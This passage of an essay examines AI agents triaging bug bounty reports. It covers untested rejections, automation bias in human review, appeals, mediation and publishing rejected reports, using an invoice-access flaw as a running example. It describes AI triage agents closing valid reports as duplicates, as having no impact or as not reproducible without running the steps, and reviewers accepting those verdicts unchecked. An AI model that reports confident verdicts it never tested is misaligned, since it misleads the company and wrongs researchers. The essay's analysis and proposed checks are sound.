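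A company may also call a report a duplicate because of a fix it has not finished. In its May 2026 bounty policy, Anthropic warned that it would probably close reports about bypassing the permission prompt in Claude Code, its programming tool, if a larger fix already under way would resolve them. It could check those closures by keeping each proof of concept and running it once the fix is ready.

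If accounts A and B share a business account whose members may see each other's invoices, testing the server again wouldn't show that the access is intended. A reviewer needs to find the rule in the shop's documentation and confirm that it still applies. Nitu warns that a well-written but outdated instruction can produce a confidently wrong answer. If the feature has changed since the shop last updated the document, or if several researchers have complained independently, the reviewer should ask the people who run the form.

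An agent might reject a report as having **no impact** on the grounds that only billing staff can open the form and they are already allowed to see every invoice. The reviewer should log in as an ordinary customer and try to open it. Reading the report is enough only when the report itself shows that there is no impact, for example when the first step is to log in as an administrator and the last is something administrators are already allowed to do.

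The record for a report closed as "not reproducible" should list the version, accounts, settings and requests the tester used, and the result. It should also show that the test could have detected the flaw. For example, if the report claims that user A can open user B's invoice, the tester can first log in as B and open the invoice, then log in as A and request the same one. If B can't open it either, A's failure doesn't show that the flaw is absent. A person then has to check the record, because an AI agent can complete every step on the wrong version without detecting the error. An "inconclusive" result can't justify closing a report as not reproducible.

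When the steps to reproduce a flaw are unclear, GitLab tells its engineers to ask the researcher or the HackerOne analyst who validated the report. If the flaw looks severe and an engineer can't reproduce it, GitLab advises asking colleagues for help. It also advises opening an internal issue when in doubt about an unclear report.

Reviewers could test the doubtful closures without undoing the savings from automation. Suppose HackerOne's agents close 23,500 reports a month and one in ten of those closures depends on disbelieving the researcher. At Elastic's estimate of 30 to 60 minutes each, testing those 2,350 reports would take seven to 15 full-time people. The one in ten is only an assumption, and if half the closures depended on disbelieving the researcher, HackerOne would need 37 to 73 people.

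If the reviewer is named, the researcher can ask them what happened in the test. The name can be a pseudonym, as long as the company knows who the reviewer is. Triagers sometimes need that protection. GitLab, for example, may leave communication about a banned researcher to HackerOne to shield its staff from abuse.

### What researchers have to supply

Reviewers can test more reports if researchers make testing easy. GitHub requires a working proof of concept that demonstrates the harm, and treats a report as incomplete if it only describes what a flaw "could lead to." Anthropic also requires a working proof of concept and may close theoretical AI-written reports as Not Applicable. HackerOne is looser in its general disclosure standards, where it asks for clear reproduction steps or a working proof of concept.

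These requirements are reasonable, especially now that AI can write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. But a missing proof of concept shows only that the researcher hasn't proved the claim. Marking the report Not Applicable deducts 5 points from the researcher and suggests to the company that there is no flaw. Asking for the missing proof or lowering the report's priority, as Mozilla does, avoids both problems.

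Researchers also have to stop before they cause harm. Anthropic forbids them to compromise accounts they don't own or to exploit a flaw further than necessary to prove it. HackerOne requires them to stop testing as soon as they find sensitive personal information. The invoice researcher can open two accounts and show that one can read the other's invoice, but must not download 1,000 strangers' invoices to prove that the flaw affects everyone. A reviewer who rejects the report because it shows access to only one invoice punishes the researcher for following the rules. The shop can check the wider effect itself on test accounts.

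A company that demands a working proof of concept should run it, or its own version, before deciding that the researcher's claim is false. GitLab tells its engineers to write their own version of an exploit so that a malicious one can't harm them. Testing the invoice form this way means sending one web request.

### Making reviewers look for themselves

When a person approves an AI verdict without checking it, the record shows who approved it but contains no new evidence that the verdict is correct. Nitu uses the term "automation bias" for the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Neither Nitu nor Elastic reports how often reviewers accept wrong recommendations.

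HackerOne advertises that 94% of Hai's recommendations are accepted, but that rate doesn't show how many wrong recommendations reviewers catch. If 6% of the recommendations were wrong, reviewers could have caught them all. If 15% were wrong, which is how often Elastic's system disagreed with its staff, reviewers must have accepted at least nine of every 15 wrong recommendations, because they turned down only 6% of the total.

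Elastic takes more care to keep its second AI reviewer independent than its human reviewer. The AI reviewer has to assess the report before it receives the first verdict, but the engineer gets an internal comment with the recommendation, the reasoning, the severity score and the AI reviewer's opinion. A confident recommendation could bias the engineer, just as a report's framing can.

The engineer could follow the AI reviewer's procedure. Before opening the comment, they would read the report and write down who could carry out the attack, what that person would gain and which test would show whether it works. For the invoice form, any customer could carry out the attack, they would gain access to other customers' invoices, and the test is a request from a second account. An engineer who has written this down is more likely to notice that the AI's argument for rejection doesn't include the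 test.

This takes time, so a company might do it only for reports that the AI recommends rejecting without a test. It could also hide the recommendation from reviewers for a random half of those reports and compare the results. Suppose reviewers reject 90% of the reports when they can see the recommendation and 75% when they can't. Seeing the recommendation then leads to about 15 more rejections per 100 reports. The comparison doesn't show which verdicts are right, so someone would have to test a sample of the rejected reports from both halves.

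Companies can also test reviewers by adding old reports of confirmed flaws to the queue, each with an AI recommendation to reject it. The share that reviewers accept despite the recommendation shows how well the review catches wrongly rejected reports. Reviewers should know that the queue includes tests, but not which reports are tests.

How a system presents its verdict also matters. At Splunk, the ticket shows the verdict, the evidence and what is missing. For an untested report, the most useful thing a ticket could show plainly is that nobody has tried the steps.

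### Objecting to a closure

When a HackerOne agent closes a report by mistake, the researcher's quickest remedy is to comment on it, which sends it back to a person. This is better than many appeal systems, because it takes a minute and Lee mentions no minimum reputation for using it. But Lee doesn't say what the person has to do. If they just read the report and accept the agent's explanation, neither the agent nor the person has tested the researcher's claim. Under the standard above, an objection that disputes the facts should lead to a test, unless the closure rests on a rule that applies whoever is right about the facts.

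If objecting is easy, reviewing the objections could become a burden. If researchers commented on 30% of 23,500 automatic closures, HackerOne's staff would have to review about 7,000 reports a month. AI tools can also write comments as easily as reports. HackerOne already asks researchers not to paste long AI-generated descriptions of possible harm into requests for mediation. It could also ask objectors to name the fact that the agent got wrong, which is easy for someone who has found a real flaw.

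HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* tells researchers to request mediation if the comment doesn't help and five business days pass without a response. The mediators have worked as security analysts, according to HackerOne's *Navigating Hacker Mediations*. HackerOne asks the program to try to settle the dispute within three business days, and may compensate the researcher from its Make It Right Fund if it concludes that the report was mishandled. Programs that don't buy HackerOne's triage service get limited support with mediation, or none.

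Other companies offer similar routes. Intigriti tells researchers who dispute a severity rating to comment with additional evidence and then request mediation. At Immunefi, a triager makes a technical assessment when the two sides disagree on a technical matter, according to Immunefi's *Mediation*. That is closer to what a researcher whose report was wrongly rejected needs, since discussion can't establish how a server responds. GitLab's customer support won't reconsider a verdict and sends researchers back to the HackerOne report or to mediation, as GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)* explains.

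Newcomers have the weakest position. They can comment but can't request mediation. Since July, researchers below GitHub's Signal threshold have had only four submissions (GitHub, 2026) in which to build a record, so one mistaken closure can use up a quarter of a newcomer's chances. Two high-severity findings qualify a researcher for GitHub's private program, which pays $20,000 for a high-severity flaw instead of $5,000, and a mistaken closure can also delay entry to it.

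Platforms could reduce this harm by deducting points for an automatic closure only after a person confirms it. They could also avoid counting unconfirmed closures toward submission limits. Spammers would keep their points a little longer, but platforms could still restrict accounts that send dozens of reports a day.

Researchers who give up need a remedy that doesn't depend on them, and GitLab has one. When a later report shows that GitLab wrongly closed an earlier one, GitLab reopens the first report and also pays the second researcher. The payment is $100 for a low-severity flaw and equals the initial bounty for a more serious one. Unlike HackerOne's scoring rules, this practice gives people a reason to report a flaw again, and it helps the company find its mistakes.

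Publishing a rejected report is the last resort, and it needs the program's approval. HackerOne also tells researchers not to contact a program's staff outside the platform, and may permanently ban anyone who demands payment by threatening to publish. Yet in the known cases, researchers got mistakes corrected by contacting developers directly or going public.

The usual disclosure deadline doesn't help when a program wrongly rejects a valid report. HackerOne's advice to programs describes a period, typically 90 days, after which researchers may publish responsibly. That period starts when the program validates the report or releases a fix, and a wrongly rejected report reaches neither point.

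GitLab is more open to publishing rejected reports. It cancels a researcher's first request to publish and suggests opening a public issue instead, but if the researcher insists, its policy is to agree unless there is a good reason to refuse. This is fair because a company that sees no security issue has little reason to keep the report secret. It is also risky if the company is wrong, since publishing the invoice report would show everyone how to read customers' invoices.

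When someone asks to publish a rejected report, platforms could require that its reproduction steps be run first if nobody has done so. The company would then either find the flaw in time to fix it or have a test result to support the rejection.
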